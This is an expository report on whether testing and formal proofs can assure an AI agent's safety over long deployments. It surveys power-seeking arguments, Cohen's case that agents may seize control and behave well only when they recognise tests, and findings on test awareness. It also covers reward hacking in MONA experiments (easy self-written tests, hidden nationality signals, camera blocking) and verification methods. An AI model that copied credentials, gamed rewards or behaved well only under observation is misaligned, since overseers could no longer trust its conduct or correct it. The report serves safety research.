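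Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments that AI threatens humanity with extinction need the third claim, and Thorstad thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

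One of his objections to the theorems replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three rooms outside it, the counting argument implies that the agent enters Dreamland under 97 percent of reward assignments. If so, designers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might see all 97 states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict whether it will accept shutdown.

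Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards. A man who helps an old lady across the road would rob her instead if someone swapped the values he places on the two outcomes, but this doesn't show that he only narrowly avoided becoming a robber. His upbringing made such a swap unlikely, and training may make it unlikely in an AI system too.

These objections are strong against the prediction that almost any capable agent will try to take over the world. The owner of the server agent can take much less reassurance from them, because a single copied password can be a serious violation. Thorstad's bank example suggests a safeguard, which is that the agent might value staying within its authority. Suppose it loses 100 points for copying the password, in addition to the 10 it already loses. That is enough to stop it in a 100-step run, where copying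 gains it only 99 extra points. In a 1,000-step run, copying gains it 999 extra points, so it copies the password anyway. Thorstad calls a related problem "rapid swamping", in which an agent can value its goals so much that achieving them outweighs even the disempowerment of humanity. A finite penalty works for a run of any length if the agent discounts the future enough. At γ = 0.99, the extra points are never worth more than 99. Without discounting, the agent needs a rule that it will not break for any number of points.

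### Trained systems need not maximise reward

All the calculations so far assume that the agent maximises its reward. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned rewards in training. The resulting system may pursue reward, pursue something that usually came with it, or have a collection of habits that serve no single goal. In the "Hot Mess" experiments, for example, failures on long tasks were often incoherent.

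Thorstad cites two cases in which a trained system learned the wrong goal. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys as well, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Another, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as it could, which led to deforestation in new environments. A short test in a dense forest would not have revealed this problem, which did not depend on the agent seeking power or even reward.

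Thorstad argues that such cases involve very simple systems and that language models understand human values much better. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model would not interpret its instructions monstrously. But answering a hypothetical question is also a very short test, and the server agent could answer a question about passwords very well in January and still copy a password in June.

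If trained systems do not maximise reward, it is harder to predict that they will seek power, but their behaviour in short runs is no better a guide to how they will behave in long ones.

### The argument that some agents cannot be tested safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that testing would fail for a particular class of powerful agents, which they call long-term planning agents. According to the host of a Center for AI Policy podcast who interviewed Cohen, the article defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The account of their argument below draws on both the article and the interview.

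1. A sufficiently advanced agent trained to maximise reward over a long period will be very good at it.
2. People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so the agent can secure more reward by taking control away from them.
3. The agent will therefore take control if it has an opportunity that it expects to succeed.
4. A test that offers a real opportunity is too dangerous to run. If the opportunity is fake and the agent realises this, it will behave well so that people deploy it.
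5. Good behaviour in tests is therefore little evidence that such an agent is safe, and nobody has another adequate way to show it.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen says in the interview that some such agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make them, and that he would relax the ban once somebody knew how.

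The claim about competence is nearly true by definition, but it is less clear which real systems it covers. In 2024 Cohen described language models as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. He thinks a system that purely imitates people is much safer, because it would not use its abilities for radically superhuman activities. Fewer systems fit that description as developers train models more heavily on the results of their actions.

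The weakest part of the argument is the step from earning reward well to seizing control of it. This step requires an agent that cares about the reward signal itself, or at least does not rule out that interfering with the signal would satisfy its goal. Cohen admits that this is less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked. He also admits that nobody knows enough about the brain to explain the difference. He expects highly capable reinforcement learners to consider more possible sources of reward, since that would help them earn more of it. This is a reasonable guess about an ideal learner, but whether actual training produces one is an empirical question.

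Developers may still get some warning, because an agent that overestimates its chances of escaping may try and fail. The warning would be most useful if agents became more capable gradually. But developers might then train the next agent until it stopped trying to escape, and they could not tell from its behaviour whether it had lost interest or had learned to wait for a better opportunity.

A fake opportunity can expose a dangerous agent if the agent believes it is real. Cohen accepts this but thinks relying on it would be a mistake. In his view, researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method works on the most advanced agents of the day, and those papers would all become irrelevant once an agent could recognise the tests. Researchers could also look inside the agent for dangerous goals, but Thorstad, who is sceptical about catastrophe, agrees that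 current systems remain difficult to interpret.

Even if every step holds, the ban requires a way to identify the agents it covers. Cohen suggests using the amount of computation used in training as a crude sign of capability, and accepts that this rule would stop some harmless systems.

### How often models recognise tests

A system does not need an advanced mind to behave well only when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. For language models, the questions are how often they recognise a test and whether they then behave differently.

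Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 they reported that signs of this recognition in a model's written reasoning rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that a model is less likely to misbehave covertly when it recognises a test, so a test that finds no misbehaviour may partly reflect that awareness.

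The figure of 20.6 percent is an imperfect measure of the problem. The true figure is higher if a model sometimes recognises a test without writing that it has. A model might also suspect a test when it is doing real work. If it suspected tests everywhere and behaved well as a result, it would be safe for as long as the suspicion lasted. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real work, because it could behave well only in the tests.

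If an agent recognises a fraction *q* of its test time as a test and behaves perfectly during it, only the remaining 1 − *q* counts as evidence. The company with the server agent needed about 58 agent-years without a serious violation. By this rough calculation, it would need about 74 if *q* were 20.6 percent, which is a manageable increase, and about 5,800 if *q* were 99 percent. The calculation assumes that the agent is no better at recognising the tests that matter most than other tests. But an administrator's password left where the agent will find it may look like bait. If the agent recognises every test of that kind, more testing will not show what it does with a real password.

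A long run can also give an agent information that a short test can't reproduce. After six months of ordinary requests from the same staff, the server agent has good reason to believe that its work is real. An agent could also behave harmlessly until a predetermined day, by which time its owner would have deployed it, as Osogami (2025) notes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*.

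### Regulating how long agents act alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, agrees with Cohen and colleagues about the danger but thinks the amount of computation used to train an agent is a poor way to identify dangerous ones. Much of an agent's ability to reason comes from computation it does while working, and if an agent keeps learning, its training is hard to separate from its use. He proposes regulating the number of actions an agent may take without human intervention.

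Under the basic rule, an agent may take *T* actions in a row if there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry a very low risk. After that, it has to stop or consult a person. A developer would give the regulator a list of the actions available to the agent, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit could count only actions that affect the outside world, not internal reasoning steps. If several agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

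This rule would deal fairly well with the password example. In runs of up to 11 steps, the agent gains nothing by copying the password, so it doesn't copy it, and the regulator allows 12 steps. In a 12-step run, the agent would gain one point by copying the password, so it does. The regulator discovers the problem at the shortest length where it can occur, long before anyone lets the agent run for a year. But the good behaviour at 11 steps still didn't carry over to 12, and the agent's small gain from copying the password doesn't limit the damage it can do with it.

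The rule also assumes that the agent's interests end at the limit. If the server agent keeps its notes and the password after a person has checked its work, copying the password can benefit it over the next hundred approved runs, even if each has only 10 steps. The limit would have to apply to the agent's memory and access as well as its actions.

Gathering the evidence would take a long time. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a violation put an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the chance of a violation per run. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 one action at a time, with 3,000 runs at each new length, would take nearly three million runs. A bound of 0.1 percent per run is also weak protection against a global catastrophe, which is Osogami's main concern. He says that the proposal would slow the growth of autonomy and that he intends it to. He has no solution for agents that end up working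 together by chance.

### Agents that plan less far ahead, or do not act

An agent at γ = 0.9 never copies the password, which suggests building agents that care only about the near future. Cohen describes one such design, Boxed Myopic AI, in his Center for AI Policy interview. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it receives during the current episode. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice could change the world outside, but nothing outside can affect the reward it cares about. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for some uses because it can't interact quickly with the economy. For example, it would struggle to look after a company's servers.

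In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar and colleagues (2025) look for a way to keep the short planning horizon without giving up long tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that follow many steps later. If the server agent copies the password during a 100-step training run, that action gets credit for a gain of 89 points and becomes more likely. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be later. Copying the password then scores −10 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no good reason for the agent to have the password will not approve, even without recognising the plan it was part of, and the copying gets no credit for the later gain.

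Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training rewarded it for passing its own tests, so it learned to write easy ones. In the second, a model reviewed loan applications in two stages, with rewards based on biased decisions, and ordinary training taught it to pass hidden information about applicants' nationality from the first stage to the second. In the third, a simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes. MONA prevented the undesired strategy in all three settings.

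These results show that the method can work when the harmful plan spans several steps. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about what would happen over a year. MONA also makes safety depend on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer thinks it is sensible for a maintenance agent to have an administrator's password, the agent will learn to copy it. The agent will also not learn excellent strategies that it could otherwise have discovered if the overseer does not understand them.

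Another approach is to train an agent to be neutral about how long it runs, so that it never gives anything up to make a long run more likely than a short one. Such an agent has no reason to resist being switched off. It may still copy the password, because it can prefer a 100-step run with the password to a 100-step run without it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose the more drastic step of building a system that does not act at all. Their "Scientist AI" would generate hypotheses about the world and use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. They intend it to have no persistent goals that could drive actions or long-term plans. It could help scientists directly or serve as a guardrail for an agent, blocking any proposed action that it estimated was too likely to cause harm.

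The server agent's guardrail would need a threshold strict enough to keep the average risk per job below about 2.6 in a million, so that the hazard accumulated over 20,000 jobs stays below 0.0513. Copying a password does no damage at the time, so the guardrail would also have to estimate what the agent might do with the password months later. The need for this kind of prediction is also what made the agent hard to assess.

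A reader on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubted that such a system would remain free of goals. The reader argued that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world failed to match reality. This is possible but has not been demonstrated. The claim that the system has no goals therefore needs its own evidence, and a short test is again a poor way to provide it.

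Commercial pressure works against all these designs. Developers now train models to work autonomously for long stretches, and OpenAI has built one that can. A model could in principle work for a year while planning only a few steps ahead. But the easiest way to train a model for long projects is to reward it when a project succeeds, which gives its earliest actions credit for results that come much later. MONA instead requires someone to judge each action. At a minute per job, a person would need about 333 hours to judge the 20,000 jobs in one simulated year, and training might require thousands of such years. In practice, another model would have to do most of the judging, and the company would need reason to trust that model too.

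## Mathematical proofs of safety over unlimited time

A proof can cover years of an agent's work without anyone having to wait that long. The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The condition therefore holds after one step, then after two, and so on for as long as the system runs.

Suppose the company with the server agent keeps two copies of its customer records. To delete a copy, the agent has to ask a small program, the gate, which deletes it only if another copy exists. The invariant is that at least one copy exists. This is true at the start. Making another copy keeps it true, and so does a deletion, because the gate always leaves at least one copy. If no other operation can remove a copy, at least one will exist after any number of operations. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so it holds even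 for an agent that plans a year ahead and behaves well only when it recognises a test.

An attempt at such a proof would have exposed the fault in the Patriot. To prove that the clock error always stays below a hundredth of a second, an engineer would have to show that no single tick can take it over that limit. But each tick, a tenth of a second long, added about a ten-millionth of a second to the error, so an error just under the limit would exceed it one tick later. The engineer could find this by examining one tick, whereas a tester would have to run the battery for about three hours to see the error pass the limit. A failed proof doesn't always reveal a real fault, because the step that breaks the condition may start from a state the system never reaches.

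A completed proof can also mislead if it relies on a false assumption. The proof about the gate assumes that operations happen one at a time. If requests to delete copies A and B arrive together, the gate might approve deleting A because B still exists, approve deleting B because A still exists, and then delete both.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

Errors like this depend on exact timing, so testers often miss them. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and perhaps only a few of these cause an error. A model checker is a program that searches all the possibilities in a simplified model of the software.

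NASA used a model checker on Remote Agent, an AI system for running a spacecraft. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues write in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that its tasks included generating activities, putting them in sequence and recovering from failures. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they applied a model checker called SPIN to part of the software early in Remote Agent's development. They found five concurrency errors, which are errors in how simultaneous processes interact. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

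Remote Agent flew on Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in October 1998. It took control of the spacecraft at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999, ran for nearly a day and handled a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team noticed that Remote Agent had not sent the ion engine the command to shut down. SpaceDaily reported that the component that issued commands had stopped while other parts of the software kept running. The team halted the experiment that afternoon.

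The cause was a deadlock, in which a process waits for something that will never come. Two parts of the program had exchanged information at the wrong moment. In McHale's article for *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, Nicola Muscettola of the Remote Agent team said that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth and never seen this bug. Those runs are evidence of how the program would behave in flight only if the flight resembled the tests.

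One of the five errors that SPIN had found before the flight was identical to the one that caused the deadlock, but in a different part of the system. SPIN could find errors only in the software that the researchers had modelled. They had to simplify the code and translate it by hand, which limited how much they could check. The deadlock did no lasting harm, and after a further six-hour run that Friday, NASA said the experiment had met all its objectives.

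### Bounding the chance of ever failing

The gate's invariant rules out a violation completely. When chance is involved, a proof can instead put an upper limit on the probability of ever having one. The proof needs a function *V* that assigns a number to every state of the system. *V* must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of *V* at the start.

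To prove this, we can freeze the system as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. After *n* steps, the average of *V* over all possible runs, weighted by probability, is still at most its starting value. *V* is at least 1 in the runs that have reached an unsafe state and at least zero in the rest, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps can't exceed the starting value. Since this is true for every *n*, it is true for unlimited time. Mathematicians call a quantity that does not rise on average a supermartingale, and a function like *V* a supermartingale certificate.

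For example, suppose a server has a safety margin of 10 units of spare disk space. At each step the margin rises by 1 with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 with probability 0.4, and the server fails if the margin reaches zero. Let $V(x)=(2/3)^x$, where *x* is the margin. The average of *V* after one step is

$$0.6\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x+1}+0.4\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x-1}=\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x}(0.4+0.6)=\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x},$$

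so *V* does not rise on average. At a margin of zero it equals 1, and at the starting margin of 10 it is 0.017. The chance that the server ever fails, however long it runs, is therefore at most 1.7 percent.

This figure depends heavily on the assumed 0.6 probability of a rise. If the true probability is 0.52, the chance of eventual failure is 45 percent, and if it is 0.5, eventual failure is certain. The algebra is correct in all three cases, but it describes the real server only if the assumed probability is right. A nine-step test would never record a failure in any of these cases, because the margin needs at least ten steps to fall from 10 to zero.

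Testing can still help by measuring how often the margin rises. Suppose a technician records 1,000 steps and the margin rises in 600 of them. If each step is an independent trial with the same odds, the technician can be 95 percent confident that the probability of a rise is at least about 0.575. A new *V* based on that figure limits the chance of eventual failure to about 5 percent. The technician has used a thousand short observations to support a claim about unlimited time, which counting failures could not do. The certificate remains valid if the odds vary, as long as the chance of a rise never falls below 0.575, whatever has happened before. But the recorded steps can't show that this condition will hold in the future.

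### Certificates for neural controllers

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) found invariants for systems controlled by small neural networks. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights at random, usually from a distribution that allows extreme values, so a controller of this kind almost always has some small chance of an unsafe action at each step. The researchers therefore limited each weight to an interval by discarding any draw outside it.

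They then trained a second network to mark out a region of states that contained every starting state and no unsafe one. A verifier searched for a state inside the region from which a single step, with any of the allowed weights, would lead outside. It solved a system of constraints that covered every state in the region, rather than relying on samples. Whenever it found such a state, the researchers added it to the training data and trained the second network again. Once the verifier showed that no such state existed, the region was an invariant, so the controller was safe for unlimited time.

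The method worked on three tasks: stabilising a simple unstable system, balancing a pendulum and avoiding a collision. The best version took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes per proof. The first two systems had two state variables and the third had three. All three followed known equations, with no randomness in the environment. Lechner and colleagues expected any such method to have trouble with larger systems.

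Proofs are harder for systems subject to random disturbances. Many methods for these systems divide the range of each variable into cells and check every combination. With 100 cells per variable, a system of two variables has 10,000 combinations and a system of ten has 100 billion billion. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that this growth has limited most earlier methods to a few variables, and describes an approach that handles at least ten. Its guarantees are "probably approximately correct", which means they hold with a chosen level of confidence and up to a chosen error, rather than with certainty.

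Other recent work addresses the possibility that a certificate's assumptions are wrong. In 2025, Emily Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger published a method for repairing controllers and their certificates by monitoring the system as it runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also concerns monitoring, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) extends certificates to decision processes whose probabilities contain parameters. The proofs can also be wrong, as in 2023, when O. So, A. Clark and C. Fan reported that the guarantees claimed for one type of certificate do not hold.

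These systems are much smaller than the server agent. Two numbers describe the state of a pendulum, but the state of the server agent includes its notes and the contents of every disk it can reach. It chooses its actions with a language model that may have billions of weights, and nobody has equations for what the staff will ask next. The gate may be only a few hundred lines of code, so it is much easier to prove something about the gate than about the agent. Such a proof rules out one route to one particular disaster.

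### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to cover much more of what an AI system does. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

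They argue that testing alone can't guarantee safety over long periods, because conditions change and powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations itself. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, a causal model that experts have audited, or a simplification of physics with a proof of soundness. A specification might be a written rule about one narrow property or, at the extreme, a complete account of everything humans want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs that a person can read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier can at least measure how much of the range of possibilities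 it has not yet covered.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. The proposal is to list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and to check the system against every item. The proof about the gate already works this way, since it holds for any request the staff make. But an administrator might bypass the gate and delete both copies. If the model includes that possibility, nobody can prove that the records will survive, and if the model omits it, the proof doesn't cover that case.

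The specification can fail in a similar way. The gate's rule counts copies as a stand-in for checking that the customer data is kept. An agent under pressure to free disk space could replace both copies with empty files of the same name, and the gate would still count two. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such stand-ins tend to fail when a capable system optimises against them.

They also give a simple calculation for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

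$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the server agent's error rate is one in a million per job, it has a 98 percent chance of completing all 20,000 jobs without an error. At one in 10,000, the chance is only 14 percent. For any fixed error rate ε above zero, the chance falls to zero as the number of jobs *n* grows without limit, so a proof that covers unlimited time in the model may support only a limited claim about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose that systems such as self-driving cars monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system with a shorter list of safety requirements takes over.

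Learning the world model from data adds its own errors. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that a model that predicts accurately can still be unsafe, because mistakes in its memory or in how it evaluates plans can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents, as they learn, build models that a verifier can analyse. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by using a simplified model of the world.

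### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of it.

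Dickson thinks most of the AI threats people fear are far harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, somebody would have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which had two billion atoms and was simpler than any human cell. A model also needs data about the starting state of what it describes. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson concludes that in the near term we can expect, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

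*Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology. It supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replied that the proposals involve narrower questions. Building a DNA synthesiser that will not make the pathogens on a list, for example, does not require simulating a human body. Dickson also describes the advocates as mostly seeking failure rates of zero, but the definition from Dalrymple and colleagues allows an upper limit on the probability of harm. Allowing such a limit helps only if somebody can defend it, which again requires a good model.

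Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated harmful plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee has to cover every plan the agent might choose, while the agent needs to predict the results of only one plan that works.

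Dickson's objection is strong where harm depends on human bodies or minds, but weaker against the gate, where nearly everything that matters is software. Even there, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas covered in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs against a specification.

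In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to fund a team dedicated to developing the machine learning for this. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than he expected and many of the capabilities would soon arrive without the programme's help. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of work on physical applications such as energy networks. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, advances in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk systems might not become openly available.

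Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser, as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million now funds open-source tools that let many AI agents write formal models and proofs together. The first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

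In its newest call for proposals, ARIA offers to fund teams that use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. An earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, is a good precedent. There, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

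Work of this kind could give the server agent's owner a much better check on the programs the agent writes. It would show that a program has certain properties, but the agent could still misuse its permissions six months later. Ammann's plan also includes automated control systems with a monitor and a backup controller, which would be closer to a guarantee about an agent's conduct.

### Agents that do not know the true world model

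The proofs so far start with a world model that somebody has supplied. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that has to learn which model is true. The agent gives a weight to each model in a large collection and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen fraction β, such as 95 percent. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose the action.

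The main safety theorem concerns an event *E* that has never happened, such as the deletion of the last copy of the customer records. Nobody has to describe *E* to the agent or even know what it is. Among the agent's models is a twin of the true world that behaves identically until *E* happens and then gives no reward ever again. If $w_E$ is the twin's initial weight, the theorem can be written as

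$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Until *E* happens, the true model and its twin make the same predictions, so any evidence changes their weights by the same factor. Only misleading evidence can lower them. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/*c* of its initial value is at most 1/*c*, by the same argument as the bound on *V*, applied to the reciprocal of the weight. If β is high enough, the twin therefore probably stays among the models that the agent considers. In the twin's world, causing *E* brings no further reward, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

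This also addresses instrumental convergence. If nobody has ever copied the administrator's password, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably see no benefit in being the first. But the protection ends once the mentor has copied it, even for a good reason.

The other assumptions are demanding. The true world must be among the agent's models, a computer must be able to recognise *E* within certain limits of time and memory, and the mentor must not cause *E*. If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, limiting the risk to 5 percent requires a β of 99.999995 percent. An agent this cautious will also avoid many things that are new but harmless. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero, but they have no bound on how long this takes. No one can run the full agent either, because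 the calculations are intractable except for very simple collections of models.

Bengio and colleagues apply similar mathematics to a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions, the role they later proposed for Scientist AI. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is true. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound holds at every time and for every proposed action:

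$$P(\text{harm}\mid \text{true theory})\le \frac{1}{\delta\,P(i^*)}\;\sup_i\,P(i\mid Z)\,P(\text{harm}\mid i).$$

Here $P(i^*)$ is the initial probability of the true theory, and *Z* is the evidence so far. The guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm under that theory, and takes the largest product. The fraction in front allows for the possibility that misleading evidence has made the true theory look improbable.

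This allowance can make the guardrail much stricter. If the true theory began with a probability of 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, the fraction equals 2,000. To keep the risk per job below 2.6 in a million, as the server agent's owner needs, the guardrail would have to block any job for which the largest product exceeded 1.3 in a billion. It could then block a job because a theory with a probability of one in a million predicted certain harm.

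The bound also holds at every time, but it applies to each action separately. Over unlimited time the risks still add up, unless the guardrail's limits shrink fast enough, as the 1/*k*² hazards did. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime at once, but only for unprecedented events.

### What undecidability rules out

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing, and better models can't remove this limit. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any program will ever delete customer records. For any program, we could write a second one that runs the first in a sealed simulation, where it can't touch the records, and then deletes the records if the first program finishes. Checking the second program would show whether the first ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine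 this for all programs.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider cites incomputability as one reason complete control of AI is unattainable. Complete control means that people can fully predict what the AI will do and that it always meets their safety requirements. The proof for the gate doesn't require full prediction. It covers every deletion the agent will request next year, even though nobody can say which ones those will be.

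Undecidability means that no checker can give the right answer for every program, but it still allows a proof about a particular program, or a checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, though engineers can reduce the number by writing software in a form that is easy to verify. If the server agent writes a maintenance script, the company can require it to supply a safety proof with the script. Checking a finished proof is a routine calculation that needs only a few hundred lines of trusted code, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, even if an AI system took weeks to find the proof.

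## Theoretical arguments about successor systems and decades

The company can make the server agent attach a safety proof to a script because the script is complete before it runs. A replacement for the agent itself is a harder case. Suppose that after a year the agent trains a new model, writes its instructions and hands over its notes and permissions. The company's guarantee applied to a particular system *S*, which no longer does the work. There might be a hundred such handovers over a few decades, and each time the company needs a reason to expect the new system to protect the customer records as well as the old one did.

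### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

The server agent can't vet its successor by working out every decision the successor will make, because if it could, it wouldn't need a more capable successor. Similarly, when Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, its programmers didn't know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. *Vingean reflection*, a page on the forum LessWrong, uses this example to explain the term, which means reasoning about a system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how an agent could reason reliably in this way about its future versions.

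In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a tile. They found that a theorem of logic obstructs the most direct way of formalising this.

Suppose the server agent acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms and rules called *T*, that the customer records will survive the action. The successor is faster but also uses *T* and follows the same policy. The agent would like to argue as follows:

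1. The successor will act only if it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Everything the successor does will therefore be safe.

*T* can't prove the second line. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves X, then X is true" only if it already proves X. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence L, "If *T* proves L, then X is true", which exists whenever *T* includes ordinary arithmetic. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves X, then X is true".

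1. If *T* proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Putting this together with what L states, *T* proves X.
2. *T* can reproduce the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if *T* proves L, then *T* proves X". With the supposition, this gives "if *T* proves L, then X is true".
3. That last statement is L itself, so *T* has proved L.
4. By step 1, *T* therefore proves X.

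Let X be the statement "the successor's next action is safe". The agent can prove that a proof of X in *T* would guarantee that X is true only if it can already prove X, which is the work it was delegating to the successor. If *T* could prove that everything provable in *T* is true, it could also prove that 0 = 1 is true if provable, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

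An agent can prove its successor's reasoning sound if it uses stronger axioms than the successor does. But the successor must then build a still weaker system, so the chain loses reasoning power at every handover. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless chain in which no agent's power falls below a chosen level. It also suggests letting the successor think but not act, which turns the problem into one that logicians can handle. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may change.

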